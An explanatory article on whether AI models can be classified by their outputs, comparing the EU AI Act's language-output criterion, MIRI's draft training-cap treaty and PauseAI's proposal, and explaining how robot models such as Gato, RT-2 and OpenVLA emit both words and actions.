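# Can AI models be classified by what they output? Unified tokenization, any-to-any models and the "no natural language" criterion

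## What does it mean to say that an AI model cannot output natural language?

Some proposals for governing AI would cap the computation used to train a large model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI wants to halt the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people at every kind of thinking, and its *Summary* (2026) keeps thresholds of this sort. A robot controller seems a long way from superintelligence, so the draft allows for exemptions for things like self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

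Suppose a ban of this kind exempts narrow models, which do one kind of job. A company wants to use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that controls warehouse robots. Its application relies solely on the claim that the model cannot output natural language, meaning English, Mandarin or any other language that people speak or write. An inspector has to decide whether this is true, but the claim could be about at least three different parts of the system. Telling them apart requires knowing roughly how a model turns numbers into words.

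### From internal state to visible result

A token is one item from a fixed list of symbols that a model reads or emits. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a language model's tokens as words or parts of words, and gives the example of a twelve-word German title that becomes 27 tokens. A token can also stand for a patch of an image, a fragment of sound or the setting of a robot's joint. Text, image, sound and action are modalities, or types of signal, and a model may read one modality without being able to emit it. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind model that takes in images but never predicts them; it emits text and actions.

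A model's vocabulary is the numbered list of all the tokens it can output. A toy model might have a vocabulary of six tokens: the words "cup", "is" and "hot", and the robot moves left, right and grip. Its network processes everything so far (an instruction, a camera picture, its own earlier output) and converts it into an internal state h, which is a list of numbers. In this example, h contains two numbers.

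The last layer of the network, the output head, turns h into a score for each token. It is a table W with one row per token, and the scores are z = Wh: multiply each number in a row by the matching number in h, then add up. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

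Every probability then lies above zero, and together they come to one. With h = (1, 0.25), the toy model gives:

| Token | Row of W | Score z | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cup | (−1, 2) | −0.5 | 4% |
| is | (−2, 0) | −2 | 1% |
| hot | (−1, −2) | −1.5 | 2% |
| left | (1, 2) | 1.5 | 31% |
| right | (1, −2) | 0.5 | 11% |
| grip | (2, 0) | 2 | 51% |

A small program then picks one token. It can always take the most probable, here *grip*, or draw at random according to the probabilities, in which case it picks a word about 7% of the time. The chosen token joins the existing sequence of text and moves, the network computes a new h, and the cycle repeats.

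If we flip the sign of the first number in h, so that h = (−1, 0.25), the probability of "is" becomes 51%, and the three words together have 93%. The output head is the same, but the internal state, which depends on what the model has just read, has changed. Reed and colleagues' Gato works the same way at full size. It uses one network with one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the context determines whether it outputs text, joint torques or button presses.

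Real output heads have the same structure but more rows. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, a teaching notebook, shows the head of a small language model, which has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Its internal state has 16,384 numbers and its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so its output head has about 2.1 billion weights, or about half of one percent of the model. Some robot models instead have an output head with no vocabulary, which gives coordinates or joint angles directly as numbers.

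So far the result is a token number, say 6. An output decoder then turns what the network emits into something usable, such as letters on a screen, pixels, sound or the closing of a gripper. (In the term "decoder-only model", "decoder" refers instead to half of an older network design, as Jurafsky and Martin explain.) *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a robot-control model built on a language model. Its output decoder reads seven tokens at a time. One sets the gripper and the other six give the movement and rotation of the arm, each on a scale of 256 steps.

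The output decoder matters because a token number means nothing without it. Gato uses the numbers 0 to 31,999 for pieces of text and 0 to 1,023 for button presses in video games, so 500 can be a piece of text in a conversation or a button press in a game.

### Three readings of the claim

In the example of the company and its warehouse robots, "cannot output language" means something different on each reading. On the interface reading, it means that users get no text back from the deployed system. On the vocabulary reading, it means that none of the symbols in the model's output head stands for a piece of language. On the competence reading, it makes the much stronger claim that nobody can get the trained network to compose meaningful text through any output route.

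One of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose we train the toy model on conversations as well as robot recordings, and write an output decoder that sends moves to the motors and discards words. The interface claim is true, because users never see any words. The vocabulary claim is false, because three of the six tokens are words. The competence claim is also false, because with suitable internal states the network produces "cup is hot" before the decoder discards it.

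Suppose the company also deletes the three word rows from W. The head can then emit only moves, so the vocabulary claim is true as well. But the rest of the network is unchanged. When someone talks to the robot, the network still reaches the internal state (−1, 0.25), which used to produce "is". With only three rows left to score, that state now produces the move left with a probability of 63%, and the arm swings to the side. The competence claim remains false because the network still has the ability to continue the sentence, and an engineer can make it talk again by restoring the rows.

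The reverse can happen if the company keeps all six tokens but trains the network from scratch on robot recordings alone. Training lowers the words' scores without removing them, so a random draw occasionally picks "hot". The vocabulary claim is therefore false, but the competence claim is true because the network was not trained on any sentences and cannot compose one. If the company then removes the words from this second model and programs the output decoder to display "Picking up the cup" whenever the network outputs grip, users receive text written by the programmer. The network itself cannot output words or compose text.

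| Version of the toy model | Interface claim | Vocabulary claim | Competence claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned to talk; decoder discards words | true | false | false |
| Learned to talk; word rows deleted | true | true | false |
| Robot data only; words still on the list | false, if stray words count | false | true |
| Robot data only; no words; decoder shows a stock phrase | false | true | true |

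Existing robot models are less clear-cut than the toy example. *OpenVLA* needed 256 action tokens, but its language model's vocabulary had only 100 spare places, so the 256 least-used tokens were overwritten. The model was then trained further and scored only on the action tokens. The interface claim is true of a robot that runs this model, but the vocabulary claim is false because the other word tokens remain. The competence claim depends on how much of the model's original ability to write survives this training, which cannot be determined from the design alone. *LLaDA-VLA* (2025), a later robot model, instead adds extra action tokens to the end of the vocabulary. When old tokens are reused, training changes their meaning. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) describes output tokens that first represented English and came to represent movements.

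### What would make the property stable

A regulator who exempts a model because it cannot output natural language presumably wants that to remain true. This inability is stable if it survives a change of output decoder, a change of settings, and modest further training.

The claim that a model cannot output natural language fails for the first version of the toy model, because its decoder discards the words and a programmer could change that in an afternoon. Such a claim can still hold as long as the company controls all access to the model. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish closed-weight models, which outsiders can reach only through an app or a programming interface, from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users of an open-weight model can write their own decoder that keeps the words.

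Settings are everything an operator can change without altering the weights: the instructions given to the model, the rule for picking tokens, and any output mask that forbids some tokens. Settings can hide much of what a model is able to output. If the picking program chooses only from the two most probable tokens, a common type of restriction, the toy model in the state (1, 0.25) will emit grip or left, never a word. Without that restriction, it again has a 7% chance of emitting a word.

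"Modest" further training is too vague without a numerical limit. Existing rules suggest some limits, though none was meant for this purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. That is far too much to count as modest. The draft treaty has a more useful limit. Scher and colleagues would let anyone train with less than 10²² FLOP without approval or monitoring, and they estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth around $500,000 in 2025, would reach that limit in about a week. The limit is one hundredth of the computation at which their ban begins. By the same ratio, further training could count as modest if it uses no more than about one percent of the computation used in the original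 run.

However, one percent of a very large training run is enough to teach an untrained network to write. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token, 10²² FLOP will train a model with one billion weights on some 1.7 trillion tokens, which is enough for it to write fluent English. If "can be brought to compose text" included this, no network would count as unable to output natural language, and the competence reading would be useless. The sensible comparison is with an untrained network of the same design that gets the same extra training. A robot model had no hidden competence if it learns to write no faster than the untrained network, but it already had most of the ability if it needs only a small fraction of the data.

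Restoring the toy model's deleted word rows takes only six numbers. In a large model it would take millions or billions, though still a small part of the whole, as the half-percent share in Llama 3.1 suggests. The deleted numbers may also still exist elsewhere in the model. Jurafsky and Martin note that language models commonly use the same table twice, once to turn incoming tokens into numbers and once, transposed, as the output head. A company that deletes word rows from the output of such a model but still wants it to read English instructions has to keep a copy of those rows at the input.

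### Why a drafter might want the criterion anyway

The criterion is appealing partly because it looks easy to check. Scher and colleagues say that they would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this beforehand. They chose to count operations because that is "relatively easy to define and measure", but the count treats a huge weather model and a huge chatbot alike. A rule about output could separate the two, and it could be checked before training starts because the vocabulary and the shape of the output head are already specified. This works only if the criterion is about vocabulary. If it is about competence, it can be tested only after the training run that the rule was supposed to permit or forbid.

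The other attraction is that models that output language have also tended to have broad abilities. The European Commission includes the ability to generate language in its working test for general-purpose models. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the guidelines' reason, which is that such models "are typically more capable". A plausible explanation is that text covers nearly everything people know about, so a network has to learn about many subjects to predict the next word well. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of what it has to learn, such as that roses and peonies are flowers, that the square root of 4 is 2 and that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*.

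But on this account, the breadth comes from training on text, and the output head only makes it visible. Training on text and language output have gone together because companies that pay for this training have generally wanted to sell a model that writes. An exemption for models without language output would give some of these companies a reason to keep training on text but remove the model's ability to write.

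## Which rules already sort AI models by what they output?

A limited search found no treaty draft, bill or campaign proposal that exempts a model because it cannot output natural language, although a full survey of national bills might find one. The closest rule in force is in the EU's AI Act, which instead treats the ability to generate language as a reason to regulate a model. Any exceptions in proposals to halt or cap training depend on what a model is for.

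### The EU's criterion

The AI Act puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU. They must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under the Act's definition, a general-purpose model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition does not mention outputs, and a company would struggle to check its own model against it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore contain a simpler test, the "indicative criterion". A model probably counts as general-purpose if:

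- its training used more than 10²³ FLOP, and
- it can generate language (as text or audio), text-to-image or text-to-video.

The amount of computation, 10²³ FLOP, is roughly what companies use to train a model with one billion weights on a large dataset. At an estimated six operations per weight per token, training such a model reaches this amount after about 17 trillion tokens.

The European Commission chose the outputs by how much a model can do with them. It argues that models trained to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but the Commission includes those that work from text because they can produce a wide variety of pictures, which makes them useful for many tasks. It cites no measurements for this ranking.

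Under the Commission's exceptions, a model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails the criterion is still general-purpose if it displays significant generality and competently performs a wide range of tasks. A lack of language output is therefore never enough by itself to put a model outside the rules.

To illustrate, the European Commission lists nine models that are out of scope. One generates text, but its training used only 10²² FLOP. The other eight used 10²⁴ FLOP. Two of them, a model for chess or video games and a model for weather or physical systems, fail the criterion as long as they cannot generate any of the listed outputs. The other six meet it, in the Commission's view, and are out only because each does a narrow job:

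- transcribing speech
- generating speech from text
- increasing the resolution of images
- filling in missing parts of images
- generating music from prompts that include lyrics
- generating sound effects

In six of the Commission's nine examples, the output test wrongly includes a narrow model, and a judgement about the model's breadth corrects the mistake. These examples can't be used to estimate an error rate, since the Commission presumably picked awkward cases on purpose. The Commission gives no example of a broadly capable model that lacks the listed outputs.

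The EU can tolerate this because a company that the criterion catches by mistake only has to contest the classification or do some paperwork. A company that wrongly ignores its duties risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Fasan's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento. Under a training ban, the more worrying mistake would be to exempt a broadly capable model because it doesn't output language. The Commission's examples offer little guidance on how often that would happen.

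### Is the criterion still current?

The July 2025 text was a draft whose content the Commission had approved. The Commission could not formally adopt it until it had been translated into all the EU's languages, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Fasan dates the adoption to November 2025 and reports the same criterion, with largely the same examples of narrow models.

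The list of outputs does not seem to have changed in 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the guidelines a publication date of 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the draft. This is probably a mistake, though there is some chance that a revised version exists. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a web page for companies, mentions a review of a different threshold, the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The same page shortens the criterion to models that "can generate language" and leaves out images and video.

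The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. They matter because the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office, which implements these rules, sent companies its first formal requests for information, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

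### What counts as language

The European Commission changed its output criterion within three months. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a first version released for comment in April 2025, set the threshold at 10²² FLOP and gave the outputs as "text and/or images". One of its examples was a model trained only on speech. The model did not meet the criterion, because speech is neither text nor an image, but the AI Office still wanted to count it as general-purpose because benchmarks showed that it could do much the same tasks as a text model. By July the Commission had replaced "text" with language in the form of text or audio, and had added a footnote that audio includes speech. The same speech model would now meet the criterion directly, given enough computation.

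The treatment of code also changed. The AI Office had listed a model trained only on code as an out-of-scope example, on the grounds that coding is a narrow set of tasks. In July the European Commission removed this example and added another footnote to specify that text includes code.

Under this footnote, a model that writes only Python generates language, even though Python is not a natural language. If a treaty borrowed the EU's test but exempted models that cannot output *natural* language, the developer of a code-only model could apply for the exemption, although a model that writes good programs can do a great deal on a computer. An inspector might object that programs usually contain English in their comments and variable names, but the developer could strip out the comments and rename the variables.

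The Commission also sets a low bar for the quality of the language. The sound-effects model in its example can generate speech, but the speech is poor and does not stay coherent over a brief conversation. The Commission still counts this as generating language. This position is far from the competence reading and closer to the interface and vocabulary readings, under which stray words may be enough. The Commission considers competence separately, when it asks whether the model can do a wide range of tasks.

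### Text in, image out

For language, the criterion depends only on the output, so a chatbot (text to text), a transcriber (sound to text) and a captioning model (image to text) all count as generating language. For images and video, the criterion also depends on the input, because the model must generate them from text. The likely reason is that a user can request almost any picture in text, while a model that receives only a damaged photograph can only repair it.

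But the European Commission does not stick to this wording. It describes models for increasing image resolution and filling in missing parts as working from images, with no mention of text, yet reasons that they "can generate images" and so meet the criterion. This reasoning looks like a leftover from the April draft, which covered any model that could generate images. In that draft, the AI Office described the resolution model as one that does not "generate images given a text description". In July the Commission narrowed the criterion to text-to-image and cut that description, which would have shown that the model no longer qualified.

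Annex XIII of the Act lists the factors for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. According to a summary by the Austrian regulator RTR, one factor is the model's input and output modalities, with large language models labelled text-to-text. The other factors include the number of weights, the dataset and the computation used for training.

### Four models with the same training budget

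Suppose that four developers each use 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Everything then depends on outputs and breadth.

The first developer trains a model that emits DNA sequences, written with the letters A, C, G and T. Computers treat a file of these letters as text. The Commission does not mention DNA, but it singled out language because models can use it to communicate and reason, and nobody uses DNA that way. The closest of the Commission's examples is the model of physical systems. It is harder to judge how broad the DNA model's abilities are. If it can find genes, predict the effects of mutations and design new sequences, the developer will describe these as one task, but a regulator might count them as three.

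The second developer trains a robot controller. If the controller learned only from robot recordings, it resembles the chess model. If the developer started from a language model, as with OpenVLA, the output head still contains most of the word tokens. The Commission does not specify whether "can generate" refers to the deployed system, the output head or the trained network. Since poor speech counts in the sound-effects example, a few stray words might count too.

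The third model turns images into other images. The criterion's wording excludes it, but the reasoning in the Commission's examples would include it. This conflict matters for a model that can sharpen photographs, colour old films, turn sketches into realistic scenes and remove objects, because the criterion determines whether or not such a model is presumed to be general-purpose. It doesn't affect a tool that only sharpens photographs, which is too narrow to be general-purpose in either case.

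The fourth model takes speech as input and outputs speech. It has no text tokens, so a naive check of its vocabulary would find no words, even though the model generates language.

| Model (10²⁴ FLOP) | Meets the EU criterion? | General-purpose in the end? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DNA model | probably not | only if its tasks count as a wide range |
| Robot controller, robot data only | no | probably not |
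| Robot controller built on a language model | unclear | probably not, if it does nothing but control robots |
| Image-to-image model | no by the wording, yes by the examples | depends on how many kinds of editing it can do |
| Conversational speech model | yes | very likely |

### When the outputs change later

A model's outputs can change after release, and its classification under the EU's rules then depends on who changed them. The European Commission treats everything the original developer does after the start of the main training run as work on the same model. If the developer of the robot controller later adds speech, the 10²⁴ FLOP still count, and the model then meets the criterion.

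For anyone else, the main test is the one-third rule, under which a company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in this example. The European Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

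The one-third rule would not reliably catch someone who adds language to a model that lacked it, because the change could take far less than a third of the original computation. The rule also assumes that the original model was general-purpose, and the Commission does not discuss a company that makes a narrow model general. The rule's underlying principle would fit this case better, because it is based on whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But a regulator could apply that principle only by examining the model itself.

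The European Commission takes a firmer line on hiding an output than on adding one, at least for the largest models. A company whose general-purpose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can still argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. It can cite weak benchmark results, for example, and the Commission advises it to describe the model's input and output modalities. But the Commission will not accept the argument that safety measures have removed the risk, because in its view the model still poses that risk. An output mask that blocks words is arguably such a measure. If a treaty took the same approach, a developer whose model writes well could not get it exempted by blocking its words.

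### Exceptions by purpose

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants to stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, unless developers can guarantee that the systems are safe. It would count a model as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² weights, used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training or is likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. PauseAI adds that "this does not target narrow AI systems, like image recognition used for diagnosing cancer". It does not define "narrow" or mention outputs.

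PauseAI's example is a program that recognises tumours. Such a program typically picks from a short list of labels, and the doctor sees a word such as "malignant" on the screen. On the interface reading, that word is language output, so a strict ban on such output would catch the kind of model that PauseAI wants to leave alone.

MIRI's draft treaty sets more detailed limits. Besides banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, *Article IV* in an online text of the treaty would prohibit any post-training run (further training of an existing model) above 10²³. Countries would have to report each run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance to an international agency, the ISIA. They would have to include all the training code in the report and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, unless it extended the deadline. The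 agency could then monitor the training, ask for copies of the model along the way and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities or behaviour.

These limits are the same for every type of output. At exactly 10²⁴ FLOP, every model in the table would be legal but reportable, and with slightly more computation, each would need an exemption.

The fourth paragraph of *Article IV* lets the agency grant carve-outs, or exemptions, for activities "such as safety evaluations, self‑driving vehicles, medical technology", and for others, in forms that its Director-General deems safe. Each needs a two-thirds majority in the agency's Executive Council. A carve-out can permit training above 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's oversight, or create a presumption of approval for smaller runs. None of this depends on whether a model outputs language, and a carve-out for safety evaluations would probably cover models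 that do, since those are the models people most want to evaluate for safety.

Classifying models by activity avoids arguments about whether DNA letters are text, but an activity describes what people do with a model, not what the model can do. The same DNA model might help to design a medicine or a pathogen. The draft compensates for this with a vote and continued oversight, so it relies on officials' judgement rather than on a technical fact about a model's output.

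The draft also limits further training. If the agency let the warehouse company train its robot controller with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, *Article IV* would cap any later post-training run at 2% of that amount, far below the EU's one third. But the draft exempts runs below 10²² FLOP from oversight. On a plain reading, anyone who had the weights could therefore use up to 0.2% of the original computation to teach the controller to talk, or to restore an ability it already had, without telling the agency.

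To get its carve-out, the company would have to persuade the Executive Council that training a warehouse robot on this scale is safe. Its claim that the model doesn't output language could support the application but would not settle it. The label "warehouse robot" would be even weaker evidence, because a single network can both control a robot arm and hold a conversation.

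## How can one model emit both words and robot actions?

DeepMind's Gato was an early model that could do both. It is small and dated now, but its design is simple enough to follow number by number, and later robot models reuse much of it. Reed and colleagues gave Gato 1.2 billion weights and trained it on 604 tasks, which ranged from video games and simulated bodies to captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Control tasks made up 85.3% of the training mix, and language and images made up the other 14.7%. (The paper's table lists 596 control tasks, so the total presumably counts each of the eight language and image datasets as one more.)

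Gato got more than half of an expert's score on over 450 of the tasks, but its replies in conversation were often superficial or wrong.

### From a torque to a token

Gato's tokenizer turns every kind of data except images into whole numbers:

| Data | Token numbers |
| --- | --- |
| Pieces of text | 0 to 31,999 |
| Discrete values, such as button presses | 0 to 1,023 |
| Continuous values, such as joint torques | 32,000 to 33,023 |

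Text and button presses that share a token number probably share an embedding too. Each token enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts, and Reed and colleagues describe one lookup table of embeddings for text, discrete values and continuous values. If the token number alone determines which entry the network uses, text piece 7 and button press 7 enter as the same embedding. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't spell it out. The overlap also affects the output head, where deleting row 7 to remove a piece of text would also remove a button press.

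Continuous values take more work. Torque is the twisting force at a joint, and a sensor might report a torque of 2.5 newton-metres. Sensor readings can be of almost any size, so Gato first squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1 with a formula called mu-law encoding:

F(x) = sgn(x) · ln(μ|x| + 1) / ln(Mμ + 1)

Here sgn(x) is the sign of x, ln is the natural logarithm, and the two constants are μ = 100 and M = 256. The reading then becomes a token in three steps:

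1. The formula gives F(2.5) = ln(251) / ln(25,601) = 0.5444.
2. The range from −1 to 1 has 1,024 equal bins, or 512 per unit. Since (0.5444 + 1) × 512 ≈ 790.7, the reading falls in bin 790.
3. Adding 32,000 gives token 32,790.

To decode the token, we subtract 32,000 to get bin 790, take the middle of that bin, which is 0.5439, and reverse the formula. The result is about 2.49 newton-metres, which differs from the original reading by 0.01. The error is smaller for small readings because a bin covers only about 0.0002 newton-metres near zero, compared with 0.05 near 2.5 and 5 near 256.

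Gato's torque commands skip the first step because actions in its training data already lie between −1 and 1. A command of 0.3, meaning 30% of a motor's maximum torque, falls in bin 665 and becomes token 32,665. When the trained network emits that token, the output decoder turns it into 0.2998. On a motor with a maximum torque of 40 newton-metres, the joint gets 11.99 newton-metres instead of 12.

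### Why Gato reads images but cannot draw them

During training, the network sees a recorded sequence of tokens s₁, s₂, … and at each position gives a probability to the token that really came next. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

Loss = −Σₗ mₗ · ln p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

summed over all the sequences in a batch. The factor mₗ is a mask. It equals 1 if token l is text or an action from the recording, and 0 if it is anything else, such as part of an image or a sensor reading.

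Suppose a recording shows a game screen followed by a button press. If the network gives the correct button a probability of 0.5, the press adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.11. The screen is masked, so it adds nothing, however badly the network would predict it. The network therefore learns to use the picture when it chooses a button, but not to produce pictures. Unlike an output mask, this mask applies only during training.

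Gato couldn't generate images even if its developers removed the mask from the loss formula. A small network converts each image patch directly into an embedding, so patches have no token numbers and the output head has no rows for them.

Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023) changed this in *RoboCat*, a robot model based on Gato's architecture. They used an image tokenizer that turns each picture into an 8 × 8 grid of tokens, and trained the network to predict the image tokens five time steps ahead as well as the next action, because this improved its performance. RoboCat's vocabulary therefore includes image outputs, but users never see them, because the researchers had no use for the pictures and left out the part of the tokenizer that could have turned the tokens back into pixels.

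RoboCat also wasn't trained to produce text. Its loss has one term for actions and one for future images, and its goals are given as images of the desired result, such as an apple in a bowl. It is the closest real counterpart to the toy model trained only on robot data, and on the competence reading, it very likely can't output language. Its architecture alone gives no reason to treat it differently from Gato.

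### How context settles what a token means

Gato emits text or robot actions depending on the sequence it is continuing, with no separate switch between them. After a series of joint readings and torques it emits more torques, and after a conversation it emits text. By default, Reed and colleagues begin each control task with a prompt taken from a recording of a successful attempt.

The output decoder uses the environment's action specification, which gives the number and type of values in one action. The environment is the game, simulator or robot that Gato is controlling. If a robot arm needs seven continuous values, the decoder collects seven tokens, converts each one back to a continuous value and sends the result to the arm. The arm moves, the new camera picture and joint readings join the sequence, and Gato starts the next action.

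A model's existing tokens can take on new meanings when it controls new hardware. Bousmalis and colleagues trained RoboCat on arms that need five or seven values per action, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to control an arm that needs 14. This arm had a three-fingered hand that was not included in the main training. Fine-tuning for a new task took between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations.

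The position of a token also matters. Schubert, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control*, built on Gato's architecture and described three uses for one network:

- Given the history and the current sensor readings, it predicts the reward, a score for how well the task is going.
- Given the reward as well, it chooses an action.
- Given the action too, it predicts the next sensor readings.

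They mostly used the third. A separate planning program generated random sequences of actions, the network predicted what each would lead to, and the planner carried out the first action of the best sequence. The network outputs only predictions, but these determine how the simulated body moves, which a list of its output types would not show.

### Turning a language model into a robot controller

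Gato learned words and actions together from scratch. Most later developers have started with an already trained vision-language model, which reads images and text and writes text, and trained it to control a robot, producing a vision-language-action model. They do this because robot recordings are scarce, and the vision-language model has already learned a great deal about objects and instructions from the web.

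*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) made two existing models emit both words and robot actions without adding any weights. It represented each action as eight whole numbers: one to end the task, three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. All except the first are on a scale of 256 steps. One of the models, PaLI-X, already had a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000, so *RT-2* used those tokens. The other, PaLM-E, did not, so *RT-2* overwrote its 256 least-used tokens, an approach *OpenVLA* later copied.

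In the PaLI-X version of RT-2, a robot action is a line of text. The token for "128" can be part of the answer to a sum or a command to keep the arm roughly where it is along one axis. Because the network can also emit a word where the robot needs a number, Brohan and colleagues limit the program that picks tokens to valid action tokens when the prompt is for a robot action. For an ordinary question about a picture, the program can use the whole vocabulary. The interface claim is therefore true of RT-2 in only one of these modes, and an operator can switch between them by changing the prompt.

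What the model learned from language also affects how the robot moves. When prompted to reason step by step, RT-2 selected a rock as an improvised hammer and an energy drink for a tired person. It learned to pick things up from robot recordings made in an office kitchen, but its knowledge about hammers and tiredness came from the web. Even if the model were blocked from outputting words, some of that knowledge would still affect the arm's movements.

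Later models use different kinds of tokens for actions. *GroundingPI* (2026) describes a model that can plan a car's path with its existing number tokens, from 0 to 999. Its language head outputs six positions, half a second apart, and a decoder converts them into metres. The π0-FAST model has its own vocabulary of 2,048 action tokens, according to *SCALE* (2026). It compresses a stretch of movement much as audio formats compress sound, then merges common patterns into single tokens with byte-pair encoding, a method text tokenizers use to build word pieces.

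*Actions as Language* (2025) describes a model that writes robot movements as lists of decimal numbers. For comparison, the researchers replaced the ten digits with ten tokens that Google's Gemma 3 language model almost never uses. The first version is readable as text, while the second looks like gibberish apart from the decimal points. But each digit has exactly one replacement, so a ten-line table converts either version into the other. A rule that classified the first output as language and the second as action would depend on a choice of tokens that any developer could reverse.

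Converting the numbers into physical movements also requires information from outside the network. *OpenVLA* sets its 256 steps to cover the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in its training data, so that a few extreme movements don't stretch the scale. If that range were 4 centimetres for sideways motion, one step would be about 0.16 millimetres. With a different table of ranges, the same token would move the arm a different distance.

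### Robot models with a separate action head

The other common design keeps actions out of the vocabulary. *SA-VLA* (2026) contrasts models that emit action tokens with models that add an action expert, a second network that produces movements directly as numbers. The action expert reads the vision-language model's "keys and values", intermediate results stored for every token the model has processed, so the model doesn't need to write anything.

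Many action experts use flow matching. The expert starts with random numbers, one for each value it has to produce, and moves them towards a sensible action in small steps. At each step it computes a direction of change v from the current numbers and the stored results, and updates the action a:

a ← a + 0.1 × v

If a gripper setting starts at 0.9 and v is −0.6 at each of ten steps, adding a tenth of v at each step brings the setting to 0.3. In training, developers mix recorded movements with random noise and teach the network which direction leads back to the recording.

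An early example is π0, from Physical Intelligence. *Bridging the Semantic-Action Gap in Visual Token Pruning for Efficient VLA Inference* (2025) describes it as PaliGemma, a Google vision-language model, with a flow-matching head. The series had reached π0.7 by 2026, according to the references in *FoMoVLA* (2026).

The vocabulary claim is trivially true of the action head of such a model, because that head has no vocabulary. But the vision-language model next to it normally has its own output head, with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of word pieces. Whether the claim holds for the whole model depends on whether the developer kept that head and whether the network behind it can still generate text.

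*DM0* (2026) describes a model that can produce both text and robot actions. It combines Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with an action expert. In one mode, it turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. In the other, it first writes out its reasoning as text, which the action expert then uses. A company could ship the robot in the first mode and truthfully report that it produces no text, even though customers could get text by switching to the second.

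During training, the vision-language part of Wall-OSS-0.5 learns about movement by predicting action tokens. When the robot runs, a flow-matching generator produces its movements as continuous actions. The training also includes 90 million examples of images and text, and X Square Robot (2026), the company that released the model, reports that it keeps broad vision-language abilities.

Other developers report that robots work better when training preserves the model's language ability. Researchers from Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime and Ropedia fine-tuned their model NEO-VLA in two ways, according to DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026). Fine-tuned on robot data alone, the model lost its ability to understand and generate text and succeeded in only 10.7% of attempts in a simulated test with unfamiliar scenes. When the researchers mixed in image and language data, it kept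 nearly all its understanding and succeeded in 69.4% of attempts. Brohan and colleagues had also found that RT-2 generalised better when they kept web data in the training mix.

The NEO-VLA comparison makes it more plausible that OpenVLA lost much of its ability to write, since its developers trained it for 27 passes over its robot data and scored only the action tokens. But NEO-VLA is a different model, and a model that fails to write after fine-tuning may still be easy to retrain. The comparison also suggests that developers who want a capable robot have a reason to keep language in its training, even if they later remove the language output to qualify for an exemption.

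The largest companies often divide the work between models. Google introduced two in July 2026. Gemini Robotics 2 is a vision-language-action model for robots ranging from tabletop arms to humanoids, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*, and ER 2 handles higher-level control. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) lists text as ER 2's only output, up to about 64,000 tokens at a time. ER 2 can still direct a robot because developers can register action models as tools for it to call, as Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* explains. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* adds that the system "can explain its approach while performing an action", but either model could be the source of the explanation.

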